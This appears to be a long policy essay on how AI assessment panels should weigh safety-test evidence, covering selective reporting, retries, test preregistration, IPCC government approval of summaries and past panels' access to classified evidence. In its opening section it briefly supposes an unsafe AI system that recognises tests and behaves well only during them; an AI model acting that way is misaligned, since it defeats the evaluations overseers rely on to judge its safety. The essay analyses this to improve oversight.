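Real tests are rarely independent. If a developer's ten tests were rewordings of one question, the system would tend to pass or fail them all. In the extreme case they would count as a single test with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and belief in safety would reach only 64%, even though the developer had fixed all ten in advance and hidden nothing. Tests that one company designs probably share some assumptions about how a model might misbehave, so the combined likelihood ratio for ten passes lies between 1.8 and 357. Independent testers with different ideas about what could go wrong would move it closer to 357.

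The pass rates matter just as much. If an unsafe system passed 70% of tests instead of 50%, passing ten out of ten tests fixed in advance would have a likelihood ratio of about 12, and belief that the system is safe would reach 92.5%. Nobody can look these rates up, and although researchers can train a model to misbehave and count how often a test catches it, such a model may differ from one that misbehaves without its developers intending it. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

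Researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. When good and bad systems pass at nearly the same rate, the likelihood ratio of each pass is close to 1, and it stays close to 1 after many passes. The same would be true if an unsafe system recognised tests and behaved well during them.

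Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a developer can retry a failed test and may get a pass. Suppose the developer allows two attempts at each of ten tests and counts one success as a pass. An unsafe system's chance of passing each test rises from 50% to 75%, and a safe system's rises from 90% to 99%. The likelihood ratio for ten passes falls from 357 to 16. The panel could correct for this if the developer reported the number of attempts.

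The example starts from even odds, but panel members may start elsewhere. Someone who thought the system had a 1% chance of being safe would move to 78% after it passed ten tests fixed in advance, but would remain below 2% if the ten passes were picked from twenty results. Members with different starting views could agree on how much a set of results should change their odds, even if they reached different conclusions. A panel could publish the likelihood ratio and the assumptions behind it, and let governments supply the starting odds.

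### Registering tests in advance

Most of the damage in the second example came from not knowing how many tests the developer had run. To address this problem in medicine, leading journals have since 2005 refused to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling patients. Readers can then see which trials took place and what they were meant to measure.

An AI developer could do the same. Before testing, it would file a list of the tests, the exact model version, the number of attempts and the passing score. It would then set a date for reporting the results, whatever they were. The developer could keep the questions private by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which is a short code computed from the document. Any later change to the list would produce a different code, so an evaluator who was eventually shown the list could confirm that nobody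 had altered it.

Registration would repair the selection problem. If the register showed twenty tests and the developer reported ten passes, the panel would know that ten results were missing. Registration would also make silence more informative. Dye's innocent explanation, that the test never took place, would apply only to tests the developer had planned and then cancelled, and the developer could be required to report cancellations. A register can't force anyone to publish a result, but a panel could use it to count each developer's missing results and estimate *s* from them.

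Registration would also help honest developers. A developer with a safe system and ten passes could raise the panel's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to 99.7% if it had registered its tests. Without registration, the panel might suspect that the developer had picked those ten from twenty tests, and the same results would raise its confidence only about as much as one pass.

Registration would be a weaker remedy for AI than for medicine, because AI tests are easier to run privately first. A drug company can hardly run a large trial in secret, since it needs patients, doctors and the approval of ethics committees. A developer can run twenty tests on its own computers, choose the ten that the model passes, register those and run them again. The model would then pass every registered test, but the likelihood ratio would still be about 1.7. Registration also can't stop a developer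 from training a model on the test questions beforehand.

An outsider could close this gap by choosing the tests. The developer would first fix the version of the model, and the outsider would then draw ten tests at random from a large pool that the developer had not seen. Because the developer could not rehearse them, ten passes would regain their full value as evidence, subject to the assumptions about independence and pass rates. This goes well beyond keeping a register, because it would require an organisation that developers trusted with access to their models and that panels trusted to choose the tests.

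## Government approval of summaries, line by line

The IPCC's member governments approve every sentence of its summaries for policymakers, but neither AI panel gives governments that power. Whether governments have it matters more when some of the evidence is secret, because an official approving a sentence may know results that the scientists who wrote it have never seen.

### From final draft to approved text

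The IPCC divides each assessment among three working groups, each led by scientists called co-chairs. The co-chairs prepare the summary of a volume while the authors write its chapters. Under Appendix A of the IPCC's principles, governments and outside experts comment on the summary when they review the volume's second draft. Governments then send written comments on the summary's final draft. For the 2014 volume on cutting emissions, the IPCC's *Comments on the Final Draft Summary for Policymakers* fills 310 pages. One objection was that the draft overstated the role of private money and neglected the public finance that developed countries owe to developing ones.

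The authors revise the summary and take it to a plenary session. An author explains a passage, delegates object or propose other words, and the co-chairs offer revisions until no delegation still objects. If the plenary cannot agree, the co-chairs can send the passage to a contact group, a smaller meeting that tries to agree on wording to bring back. A single conclusion can take hours, and the sessions sometimes run through the night.

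Under Principle 10 of its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) must use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. If consensus proves impossible, the delegates who disagree have to explain their views, and the IPCC records these on request. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, still cited this principle in slides published by ENSSER (2025), a network of scientists. The rules don't require a session to delete a sentence because of one objection, but in practice it can delete the disputed passage, which is quicker than recording who disagreed and why.

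The rules on summaries require delegates to consult the chapters' lead authors but don't give those authors a veto. Their power comes from the requirement that a summary be consistent with the chapters, so an author who can show that the chapters don't support a proposed wording has a strong case against it.

For example, in Berlin in 2014, the United States wanted the summary to say that gases other than carbon dioxide made up about 25% of cumulative emissions since 1970. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), an author replied that researchers had not calculated cumulative totals for those gases to the same degree, and that the figure would be inconsistent with the literature. The delegates settled on a sentence about annual emissions, for which the authors could support the 25% figure.

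Governments approve a summary line by line but only accept the chapters, meaning that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced. The cover of a volume must state that the working group accepted the report but did not approve it in detail. The IPCC uses an intermediate step called adoption for the longer text of a synthesis report, which combines the volumes. Delegates go through that text about a page at a time.

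Approval of the summary can also lead to changes in the chapters. Once governments have accepted a volume, its authors may make only editorial corrections and changes that bring the chapters into line with the summary. They must list these changes in writing. When the IPCC accepted the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, it also noted the changes to the underlying volume. A reader checking whether the chapters support an approved sentence may therefore need that list too.

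### How much governments change

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts that governments received with the approved texts of all eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary got longer. The table also shows how much text the revisions removed.

| Summary | Growth in words | Words deleted for every 100 added |
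|---|---|---|
| Physical science, 2007 | 25% | 7 |
| Impacts, 2007 | 17% | 47 |
| Cutting emissions, 2007 | 53% | 11 |
| Synthesis, 2007 | 31% | 17 |
| Physical science, 2013 | 20% | 13 |
| Impacts, 2014 | 25% | 12 |
| Cutting emissions, 2014 | 27% | 33 |
| Synthesis, 2014 | 35% | 9 |

The two summaries with the heaviest deletions, on impacts in 2007 and on cutting emissions in 2014, also lost the most charts. Both came out of unusually tense sessions. Mach and colleagues point out that the tension may have caused the deletions, or that heavily rewritten drafts may have made the sessions tense.

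They also classified every revision to the 2014 summary on impacts by its purpose. The summary's authors made 598 of the 886 revisions before the plenary, in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, explanation or scientific rigour. The other 288, made during the plenary, more often added examples, changed the emphasis or made a finding more relevant to policy. About 6% of the purposes recorded for the plenary revisions concerned how strongly to qualify a finding.

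Sensitive passages usually grew as well. In the 2013 summary on physical science, the findings on cumulative emissions went from 145 words to 275, although they were among the most disputed parts of the text. These findings led to the idea of a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can emit while staying below a given temperature. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how this idea entered the IPCC's reports, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage. The chapter's authors had heard beforehand that some governments would object, and had made sure each sentence in the chapter was supported.

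These results are reassuring, but the method has limits. A word count can't show whether a passage got weaker, since adding a qualification makes it longer. Mach and colleagues judged the purpose of each revision themselves, and one of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group whose summary they studied most closely. They knew why each change had been made, which an outsider could not have learned from the drafts, but they also had a reason to think well of the result. The comparison also starts with a draft written by authors who knew that governments would have to approve it, so the study could not detect any findings they had already left out because they expected to lose them.

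### The income groups in Berlin

Governments from 107 countries met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary on cutting emissions. The draft showed emissions for each of the World Bank's four income groups. Industrialised countries had emitted the most since the industrial revolution, but their emissions had begun to level off, while those of upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly. Both findings were awkward for the countries concerned, because governments were due to conclude a new climate agreement in Paris the following year and the findings could influence who would have to cut emissions.

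A contact group spent three days discussing the income groups. The authors explained that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that researchers commonly used it. Using four groups also gave the clearest separation between similar and dissimilar countries. Opponents replied that income alone left out history, that a country's income in one year was a poor basis for classifying it over decades, and that the World Bank had not designed its categories for climate policy. They proposed categories such as developed and developing countries, or the five world regions used in the chapters. The authors answered that these alternatives would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low.

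These objections were partly scientific. Any grouping highlights some differences and hides others, and no one can determine from the literature which ones a summary for negotiators should highlight. But the opponents also openly called the issue political, because negotiators would use the summary in the climate talks. Some accused others of manipulating science for political purposes.

On the last day the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section, except in a footnote on method, and keep four groups much like the old ones. Several countries refused. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair, told the plenary there was no consensus and proposed deleting the figures. The summary lost three figures and part of a fourth, including one that grouped countries by region instead of income.

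The contact group then failed to agree on replacement text and deleted two paragraphs and part of a third on how emissions differed between groups of countries. The United States, Norway, France and others wanted at least to keep the references to the relevant chapters, so that readers could find the missing material. Saudi Arabia opposed this, and the group deleted those too. Germany tried to restore an earlier draft's statement that ten countries accounted for about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2010, but delegates could not agree on that either.

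The chapters and the volume's technical summary kept all of this material. Within three months, *Science* had published three articles by authors of the volume, including one by David Victor and two other authors with a figure adapted from the technical summary. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) reports that they warned that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had worked on for years and agreed were robust. Robert Stavins, an author who wrote about the session on his blog, complained that governments had insisted on changes for purely political reasons.

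Edenhofer and Jan Minx, who ran the working group's support staff, defended the approved summary as scientifically credible. They compared scientists to mapmakers who chart the possible routes and politicians to navigators who choose one. According to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from his institute, PIK, Edenhofer thought the difficulty lay in separating facts from values and that new procedures would not remove it. The comparison helps explain the dispute but doesn't resolve it, because the delegates were arguing about what the summary should include.

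The third article, *Political implications of data presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014), acknowledged that figures have political implications but still supported government approval. In a passage Pidcock quotes, Dubash and his colleagues call approval "precisely what makes the IPCC distinct from any number of technical reports". On this view, authors should expect governments to read political meaning into a chart and work with them on how to present it, rather than try to insulate the summary from politics.

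### One sentence from draft to approved text

Delegates in Berlin also argued over a draft sentence that attributed "80% of the recent GHG [greenhouse gas] emissions growth from 2000 to 2010" to burning fossil fuels, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Saudi Arabia, supported by Venezuela, Egypt, Qatar and others, wanted the sentence to cover 1970 to 2010 and to leave out the words "fossil fuels". It said the share would be lower over those four decades. China asked for the sentence to cover all greenhouse gases.

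Germany and Slovenia defended the draft because the last decade mattered most to policymakers. Rajendra Pachauri, who then chaired the IPCC, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility" and would make headlines. Belgium's delegate reminded the others that they had come to write a summary for policymakers, not by them. The co-chairs moved the discussion to an informal group.

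The approved sentence attributes about 78% of the growth in emissions between 1970 and 2010 to carbon dioxide "from fossil fuel combustion and industrial processes". It ends with a clause about "a similar percentage contribution for the period 2000-2010".

Saudi Arabia got the longer period, and the striking statement about the recent past became an afterthought. But the term "fossil fuel" stayed in, and the longer period did not reduce the share much, although Saudi Arabia had expected it to. The new wording would make a worse headline, but it contains more information, including the fact that the share had hardly changed in forty years. The authors could answer the objection because they had data for both periods.

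Another compromise made the summary less precise. The draft stated with high confidence that more than half of carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, had occurred in the last 40 years. China questioned the rating because some of the data were very uncertain, but the authors replied that the finding still held. The delegates removed the tonnages, replaced "more than half" with "about half" and kept the high confidence. The change was sound, since a vaguer claim is easier to be confident about. But a reader who sees only the approved sentence can't tell that the authors' estimate was 55%.

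### Dilution and ownership

In Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Field, the co-chair of the working group on impacts, said that scientists can move findings into or out of a summary, but governments can only move them out. He thought this was why the IPCC's findings "always feel so measured and carefully couched". The summaries grew because governments asked for explanations and examples that the authors could take from the chapters, but governments could not add findings of their own.

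Dilution is therefore a real problem, but it affects some passages more than others. Many became clearer or more detailed, while passages about who emits how much and what countries owe one another lost the most. These are the subjects on which governments most need a common set of facts before they negotiate. In the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

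In return, governments take some responsibility for the result. Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that because all governments had approved the latest report, they had "full ownership of its contents". A minister can hardly dismiss a sentence her own delegation agreed to. Field told Inside Climate News that the process was "a little jewel" because scientists could test their explanations on the people who would use them. In *Governmental Approval*, a chapter on how this ownership comes about, Kari De Pryck notes that approval is supposed to make reports more relevant to policy, but finds that governments sometimes make them irrelevant.

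The evidence that line-by-line approval gives governments a sense of ownership is weaker than the evidence that it dilutes the text. Researchers can look for dilution by comparing drafts, but there is no identical body without government approval against which to compare the IPCC's influence. Much of the testimony about ownership comes from people who ran the process. Still, it is plausible that a text approved by China, Saudi Arabia and the United States is harder to dismiss in a negotiation than one by scientists alone.

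For climate change, the exchange looks reasonable because the full volume is public. A government that deletes a chart from a summary can't delete it from the chapters, and anyone can publish it again, as Victor and his colleagues did. A panel would lose more if it produced only a short text and let governments approve all of it.

### Recent sessions and the American withdrawal

Disputes over fossil fuels have continued. The New Republic reported that the sixth assessment's summary on cutting emissions went through the longest approval session in the IPCC's history. The 63-page summary condenses a volume of nearly 3,000 pages, and the magazine found that it contained hardly any direct language about the need to phase out coal, oil and gas.

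The IPCC approved its latest summary, for the synthesis report that concluded the sixth assessment, in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023. Finland tried to add a statement that fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the statement was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which relied on a climate journalist's Twitter posts.

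The next summary is for a special report on cities. Under a schedule that the IPCC adopted in 2024, governments receive the final draft on 11 December 2026 and meet to approve the summary from 15 to 19 March 2027. This last stage takes 14 weeks if there are no delays. The UN's AI panel wrote its whole preliminary report in about half that time, and a similar approval stage might have delayed the report until after the Global Dialogue it was meant to inform.

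The United States will probably not attend in March. It stayed away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The IPCC counts every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization as a member, so a later administration could presumably return by sending a delegation.

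The withdrawal also shows that approving a summary does little to bind a government. American delegates had joined the consensus on the Interlaken summary less than three years earlier, under a different president. The IPCC can still approve summaries without the United States, because consensus requires only the governments that attend. But American delegates will no longer be able to block sentences or defend them, as they did in Berlin when they tried to keep the chapter references.

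### How the AI panels agree on their text

Neither AI panel needs government approval for its text. The International AI Safety Report's writers decide what to do with the advisory panel's comments. Governments that nominate advisers therefore get something like the IPCC's comment round, but not the plenary that follows it.

Governments respond to the UN panel's report only after it is public. The panel's standard of "broad consensus" among its members is easier to meet than the IPCC's, because a member who dislikes one sentence can let it pass without endorsing it.

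| Body | Who agrees on the text | What governments can do | Position of the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Authors and government delegates, by consensus, for the summary | Reword or delete sentences in the plenary | Ordered withdrawal in January 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | The writers, under the chair | Comment through nominated advisers | Nominated an adviser for the 2025 edition, but not for 2026 |
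| UN panel | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Appoint the members and respond after publication | Voted against the appointment of the members in February 2026 |

The General Assembly adopted the UN panel's founding resolution without a vote, so the United States did not formally oppose it then. Six months later, the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel nevertheless has two American members.

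American opposition has therefore affected each body differently. The IPCC's approval sessions have lost a delegation, and the International AI Safety Report has lost one adviser's comments. The UN panel has lost political support, but the group that agrees on its text has not changed. Because no government has to approve the findings of either AI panel, Washington could not block their reports by objecting. It also has no reason to regard the reports as its own, which matters because most of the companies with the evidence these panels lack are American.

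### What approval would do with secret evidence

Some governments might still ask for a say over an AI panel's text, especially if the panel described what particular countries' systems can do. Suppose a panel adopted the IPCC's approval procedure and wrote in its draft summary, with high confidence, that current AI systems can't carry out a certain cyberattack without human help. The published experiments all support this, but one of the governments reviewing the draft runs a secret project whose system carried out the attack last month.

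The delegate can't correct the sentence. A new finding would need support in the chapters, which contain only what the authors could read and cite. If the delegate disclosed the result anyway, perhaps illegally, the authors would still need a document to show reviewers. The test also took place after the literature cut-off date. So Field's valve works as he described, and even a government that wants to add the decisive result to the summary can't do so.

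The delegate can still get the sentence removed. Principle 10 requires delegates to explain their differing views, but nobody can check whether the explanation is the real reason. A delegate could argue that "high confidence" is too strong for such a young field, or that naming an attack would help criminals. Either argument might be reasonable, and the delegate might even believe it, because a government could instruct its officials to oppose a sentence without telling them what its intelligence services know.

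In this example, the deletion would improve the summary because the sentence was false. But a government could use the same power to remove a true sentence. Suppose the draft warned, based on a few good studies, that systems might soon be able to carry out the attack. A government that already has such a system might want its rivals to think the capability is years away, and it could question the studies until the authors dropped the warning. In both cases the government's objections would sound scientific, and the authors couldn't tell whether the deletion had removed an error or a valid warning.

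Other delegations might try to infer from the objection what the government knows. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it has secret results contradicting the sentence. If it does, it objects 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, it still objects 30% of the time for ordinary diplomatic reasons. An objection then raises the chance from 10% to 25%. If the government would object 60% of the time without such results, the chance rises only to about 14%. An objection is therefore weaker evidence when delegates often argue over wording, as they did all week in Berlin.

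A government with a secret to protect would know that its objections could reveal it. It might object to many harmless sentences to hide which one matters, or raise its objection in a contact group. In its account of Berlin, Earth Negotiations Bulletin usually named the countries that spoke in plenary, but in the contact groups it mostly referred to "some countries" or "a developing country". The government might also decide that any objection would reveal too much, and let a false sentence pass.

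That last possibility is the most worrying, because government approval would give a false statement more authority than scientists alone could give it. Readers would see that the United States, China and every other government on the panel had approved a statement that AI systems can't carry out the attack. They might reasonably assume that the governments with secret projects had checked it against what they knew. But under the IPCC's rules, approval means only that the summary is consistent with the chapters. A delegate could honestly confirm this while knowing that the chapters were wrong.

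An AI panel could reduce this risk by limiting what the governments approve. If the summary stated that no published experiment shows a system carrying out the attack, the sentence would be true whatever the secret files contain, and no reader could take a government's approval as a comment on those files. Governments can't add secret findings to a summary, but a delegate who knew the secret evidence could propose this limit on the public finding without revealing any of it. The authors would have no reason to refuse, because the chapters support the wording.

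Publishing drafts, as the IPCC does, would help too, because readers could compare the final draft with the approved summary and see which sentences were removed. A panel could also list each deletion with the countries that asked for it and their stated reasons. The list would draw attention to a government that repeatedly opposed statements about one capability, though it would not show which reasons were genuine. That attention might also discourage delegates from objecting to a sentence they knew to be false.

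The AI panels' current rules prevent a government from deleting a finding, but they don't keep secret knowledge out of the discussion. An adviser whose government has classified results can suggest softer wording in a comment on the International AI Safety Report, and the writers can ask for published evidence and ignore the suggestion if there is none. A member of the UN panel who has worked on a confidential project could argue against a sentence without being free to explain why. Like IPCC authors in a plenary, the other members would then have to respond without knowing whether evidence supported the objection, although a single objection would have less force under a broad consensus rule.

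## Letting panel members see secret evidence

Panel members could judge such an objection better if they could read the secret evidence. Governments have sometimes made this possible. In the 1950s they sent measurements of radioactive fallout to a United Nations committee. Since the 1980s the US government has several times opened classified files to outside scientists, who then wrote public reports. These cases differ in what the governments handed over, who read it and how much of the result the public could check.

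### Fallout from secret weapons tests

In March 1954, radioactive dust, or fallout, from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Other governments wanted to know how much harm the tests were doing, but the countries that ran them kept most of the details secret. The UN General Assembly resolution *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955) created the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The United States, which ran many of the tests, had introduced the proposal, and it passed without a vote.

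UNSCEAR had 15 member states, including the only three that had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Each state sent a delegation, and some delegates, including all three from Argentina, worked for their country's atomic energy agency. During the debate on the resolution, one delegate told the UN General Assembly (1955) that he had no strong objection to calling the committee "scientific", but assumed that it would not be an academic body.

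The committee compared reports that governments sent it on radiation levels and experiments with radiation, and made no measurements of its own. The World Meteorological Organization advised on where and how to collect samples so that figures from different countries would be comparable. Each government chose what to submit, and no delegate could inspect another country's test site. The delegates held their first full session in March 1956, according to IAEA's *UNSCEAR*, and adopted their report unanimously in June 1958. The United Nations (1958) distributed it that August.

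The delegations recorded some of their disagreements in footnotes. The Soviet delegation wanted the committee to conclude that nuclear tests should stop immediately. Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic (Egypt and Syria) supported the proposal, ten delegations voted against it, and India and Belgium abstained. India proposed a statement that tests were the main source of the current rise in worldwide contamination. Five delegations voted for it, including the United States, five voted against it, including Britain, and five abstained, including the Soviet Union.

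India's proposal failed even though it was a statement of fact and the delegates had collected data on it from many countries. But readers of the footnotes could see that it had failed and which countries had opposed it. When governments remove a sentence from an IPCC summary, its readers can't see this much.

UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) credits the committee's first report with laying the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Historians are more sceptical. Herran (2013), in *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, describes how governments used diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques to control the committee's scientific debate and public image. He also credits the scientists with forming an international network that aspired to objectivity and political independence. The historian Soraya Boudia has suggested that political leaders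 used the committee's expertise to restore public trust.

National studies were no more free from this influence. Scientists at the US National Academy of Sciences negotiated the study behind its 1956 radiation report with the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the American nuclear tests, even though the Academy had a reputation for detachment.

Governments could influence the debate more easily than the measurements, because fallout crosses borders. Scientists in Japan, India or Sweden could measure the radioactivity in their own rain, soil and milk, so they might have caught a testing power that submitted false figures. The committee did not need to know how the bombs worked, but it did depend on the testing powers for some information, such as estimates of how much debris remained in the upper atmosphere and would fall later. The Atomic Energy Commission also taught others how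 to measure fallout, and in 1958 it publicised a six-week course on it through State Department channels.

AI evidence of this kind would be harder to check. Researchers in other countries could repeat some of a government's tests of a commercial model, but they could not test a secret one.

### Physicists and laser weapons

The chair of the embassy-illness committee wanted experts with security clearances to do the follow-up study. The American Physical Society (APS), the professional body of American physicists, had tried this in the 1980s. In March 1983, President Reagan had announced a programme to develop a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Some of the proposed defences were directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles in flight with lasers or particle beams. The APS asked a group of physicists to judge how close the technology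 was.

The Pentagon's head of research endorsed the study, and the group had access to classified information and extensive help from agencies, laboratories and contractors. The president's science adviser had offered to try to arrange federal funding, but the group turned this down, and the APS paid for the study with two grants of $200,000 from private foundations.

Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (1987) describes the security review. On 25 September 1986 the APS group gave the SDI office a report of more than 800 typed pages, which it believed contained nothing classified. In December the office replied that it considered about half of it classified. The two sides met just before Christmas and went through the text paragraph by paragraph. The physicists then rewrote the disputed sections, often substituting their own calculations or references to published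 work.

Lawyers and classification officials at the SDI office, the State and Energy Departments, the three armed services and the Defense Secretary's office then read the new version. In March 1987 the SDI office returned a text with so many cuts that the physicists rejected it. They negotiated the return of some of the missing material and made a few last changes in April. The APS released the report on 23 April, seven months after the group had submitted it. According to Cohen's *Classified SDI Report Revised for Publication*, the group had originally planned to publish it in a journal's January issue.

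The physicists concluded that even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision about whether the weapons would be effective. Their main reason was that the beams had to be at least tens or hundreds of times brighter than existing ones. Other physicists could check much of this argument, because the required brightness can be calculated from the distance to the missile and the energy needed to destroy it.

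According to Physics Today, George Pake, the chair of the society's review committee, wrote in the letter accompanying the report that the group had seen classified information and that the basic conclusions would therefore "not be invalidated by any existing information not available to the public." Probably the most valuable result of the group's access was that Pake could assure readers that the government had no secret laser that made the published physics irrelevant. But readers without a clearance had to take this on trust, and the assurance did not cover lasers powered by nuclear explosions. The group had agreed from the start not to evaluate those, because the subject was inherently classified.

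Pake called the deletions "small but significant". He thought the only important loss was detail about some countermeasures, the steps an enemy could take against the weapons. The day after the release, Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, accused the physicists of making unsubstantiated assertions about whether a defence in space could survive. That depends largely on an enemy's countermeasures, so the missing passages might have answered some of his criticism, but the physicists could not cite them in reply.

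Other critics disputed the published estimates. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, responded with a 70-page paper. In *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (1987), he and the leaders of the APS study, Bloembergen and Patel, argued over whether its estimate of a decade or more was too pessimistic. The SDI office circulated the APS report with material giving its own perspective. In SDIO's *Selected Material Concerning Directed Energy Weapons*, the head of its directed-energy office invited further discussions, "both classified and unclassified", though the public could follow only the unclassified ones.

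### Cryptography and the argument from secret knowledge

In the early 1990s American companies wanted strong encryption, which encodes messages to keep them secret, for their products. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies feared that they would no longer be able to read the messages of criminals and foreign governments. Participants in the debate often cited classified information that they could not disclose. In November 1993 Congress asked the National Research Council, which carried out studies for the national academies, to examine cryptography, and ordered the defence agencies to cooperate fully.

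Thirteen of the committee's 16 members received full clearances. The members included a retired official of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of modern public-key encryption and a prominent critic of the agency. In the preface to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the members describe themselves as a surrogate for people who feared that secrecy was hiding "the worst". They tried to ask the questions that these people would have asked.

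The 13 cleared members concluded that the public could reasonably debate cryptography policy without classified information. The secrets mattered for specific operational decisions, such as how to treat a particular country, but the general outline of policy required knowing only that some countries would always be friendly and others unfriendly. The committee published one unclassified report with no classified annex, and the cleared members offered to give classified answers to criticisms that involved classified material.

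Even with this access, the members did not defend the government's position. The committee recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States and that the government should progressively relax its export controls. This helped the public because officials could no longer easily say that anyone who knew the secrets would agree with them.

The committee admitted that it could not tell whether an agency had withheld information it had not heard or whether that information did not exist. It gave two reasons for thinking that the agencies had cooperated. Several members had worked with them on classified matters and heard nothing in the briefings that contradicted their experience. The agencies also had every motive to make the best possible case for their positions.

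An agency that wanted strict controls had a reason to disclose any secret that supported them, but might have withheld one that showed they were useless. The committee recommended looser controls, so hidden evidence of that kind would only have strengthened its recommendation. If it had recommended strict controls, readers would have had more reason to wonder what the agencies had left out. A panel that reads an agency's secret files can therefore be more confident in its conclusions when it disagrees with the agency than when it agrees.

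### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. The United States signed it, but the Senate refused to approve it in 1999. Senators worried that American weapons might become unreliable without tests and that other countries might test in secret. The White House later asked the National Research Council to update a 2002 study of these questions.

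For the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the committee read the National Intelligence Estimate on the treaty, a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies, and other intelligence reports. It wrote a classified and an unclassified version, with the same findings and recommendations except in a few places where the unclassified version paraphrases classified passages. The committee found, for example, that the United States was better able to maintain its weapons without tests than expected in the 2002 study.

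Researchers outside government could check part of the evidence. Underground explosions shake the earth, and academic seismologists have their own instruments, so they could test the claims about which explosions monitors would detect. They could not check the claims about the condition of American warheads in the same way.

The National Research Council finished its peer review in March 2011 and sent both versions to the government agencies that had commissioned them. The public version came out on 30 March 2012, when the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2012) called it "long-awaited". The security review therefore took about a year. The committee updated some data during that year, but parts of the text still described the situation as of March 2011.

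Two of the peer reviewers, Paul Robinson and John Foster, were former directors of nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Research Council neither asked its reviewers to endorse the conclusions nor showed them the final draft. After the report's release, Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, discussed questions they thought the report left open. An ordinary reader can't tell how much such a disagreement among well-informed people depends on strategy and how much on the interpretation of classified facts.

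### The price of access

| Evidence | Who read it | What the public could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout data, 1958 | 15 national delegations, which read what governments submitted | Whether governments had left anything out |
| Laser weapons, 1987 | The study group | The cut passages, and the assurance that no secret fact would overturn the conclusions |
| Cryptography, 1996 | 13 of the 16 members | Whether the classified briefings were as unimportant as the 13 said |
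| Test ban, 2012 | The committee | The intelligence estimate behind some findings |

Researchers can repeat each other's experiments or at least examine the data, but readers can't check a classified document, so they have to rely on the people who saw it. The cryptography committee earned more trust than a group of insiders would have because its members came from opposing sides. Readers could reason that Hellman and a former National Security Agency official would not both have signed a misleading account.

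The holder of the evidence also gains control over the report's text. A security reviewer can make a report misleading without wanting to change the panel's conclusions. Suppose an AI model fails at a cyberattack nine times, then succeeds when the testers give it different instructions. The reviewer has a good reason to delete the description of the tenth attempt, since it would help criminals. If the panel can't even mention that attempt, readers will see only nine failures. In the laser study, the deleted material described ways to defeat the weapons, so the physicists' published case for doubt was probably weaker than the one they could have made.

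A panel has some power to resist censorship. The APS physicists rejected the first censored version of their report and got some of their material back, partly because the government had publicly endorsed the study and had not paid for it. They could also get around many of the cuts, since a physicist can often recalculate a classified number from published principles. An AI panel would find this harder because nobody can yet calculate from first principles whether a particular model can carry out an attack. If the panel is not allowed to cite a test of the model, it has little to use instead.

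Delay would do more harm in AI than in the other fields. The physicists were assessing weapons they did not expect anyone to deploy before 2000, so seven months made little difference. At the rate of progress the UN panel cites, the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete would at least double during such a review. Clearances also take time. The last member of the cryptography committee to get one received it about five months after the first meeting, which is longer than the UN panel took to write its preliminary report.

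### Whose secrets could the UN panel read?

All three American studies used one government's secrets, and that government could clear the members because they were its citizens or had long worked with it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists two Americans, two Chinese, one Russian and one Iranian among its members. The United States normally grants clearances only to its citizens. The Americans might be allowed to read American files and the Chinese members Chinese files, but it is hard to imagine either government clearing all four.

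Allied governments accept one another's clearances for some purposes. Fourteen of the panel's 40 members come from NATO countries, and five come from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which share intelligence especially closely. A subgroup made up of the 14 NATO-country members would be about the size of the whole cryptography committee. But it would exclude every member from Africa, Latin America, China, Russia, Iran and India. The UN General Assembly required balanced geographic representation on the panel, and many governments would distrust a finding that depended on the word of a Western subgroup.

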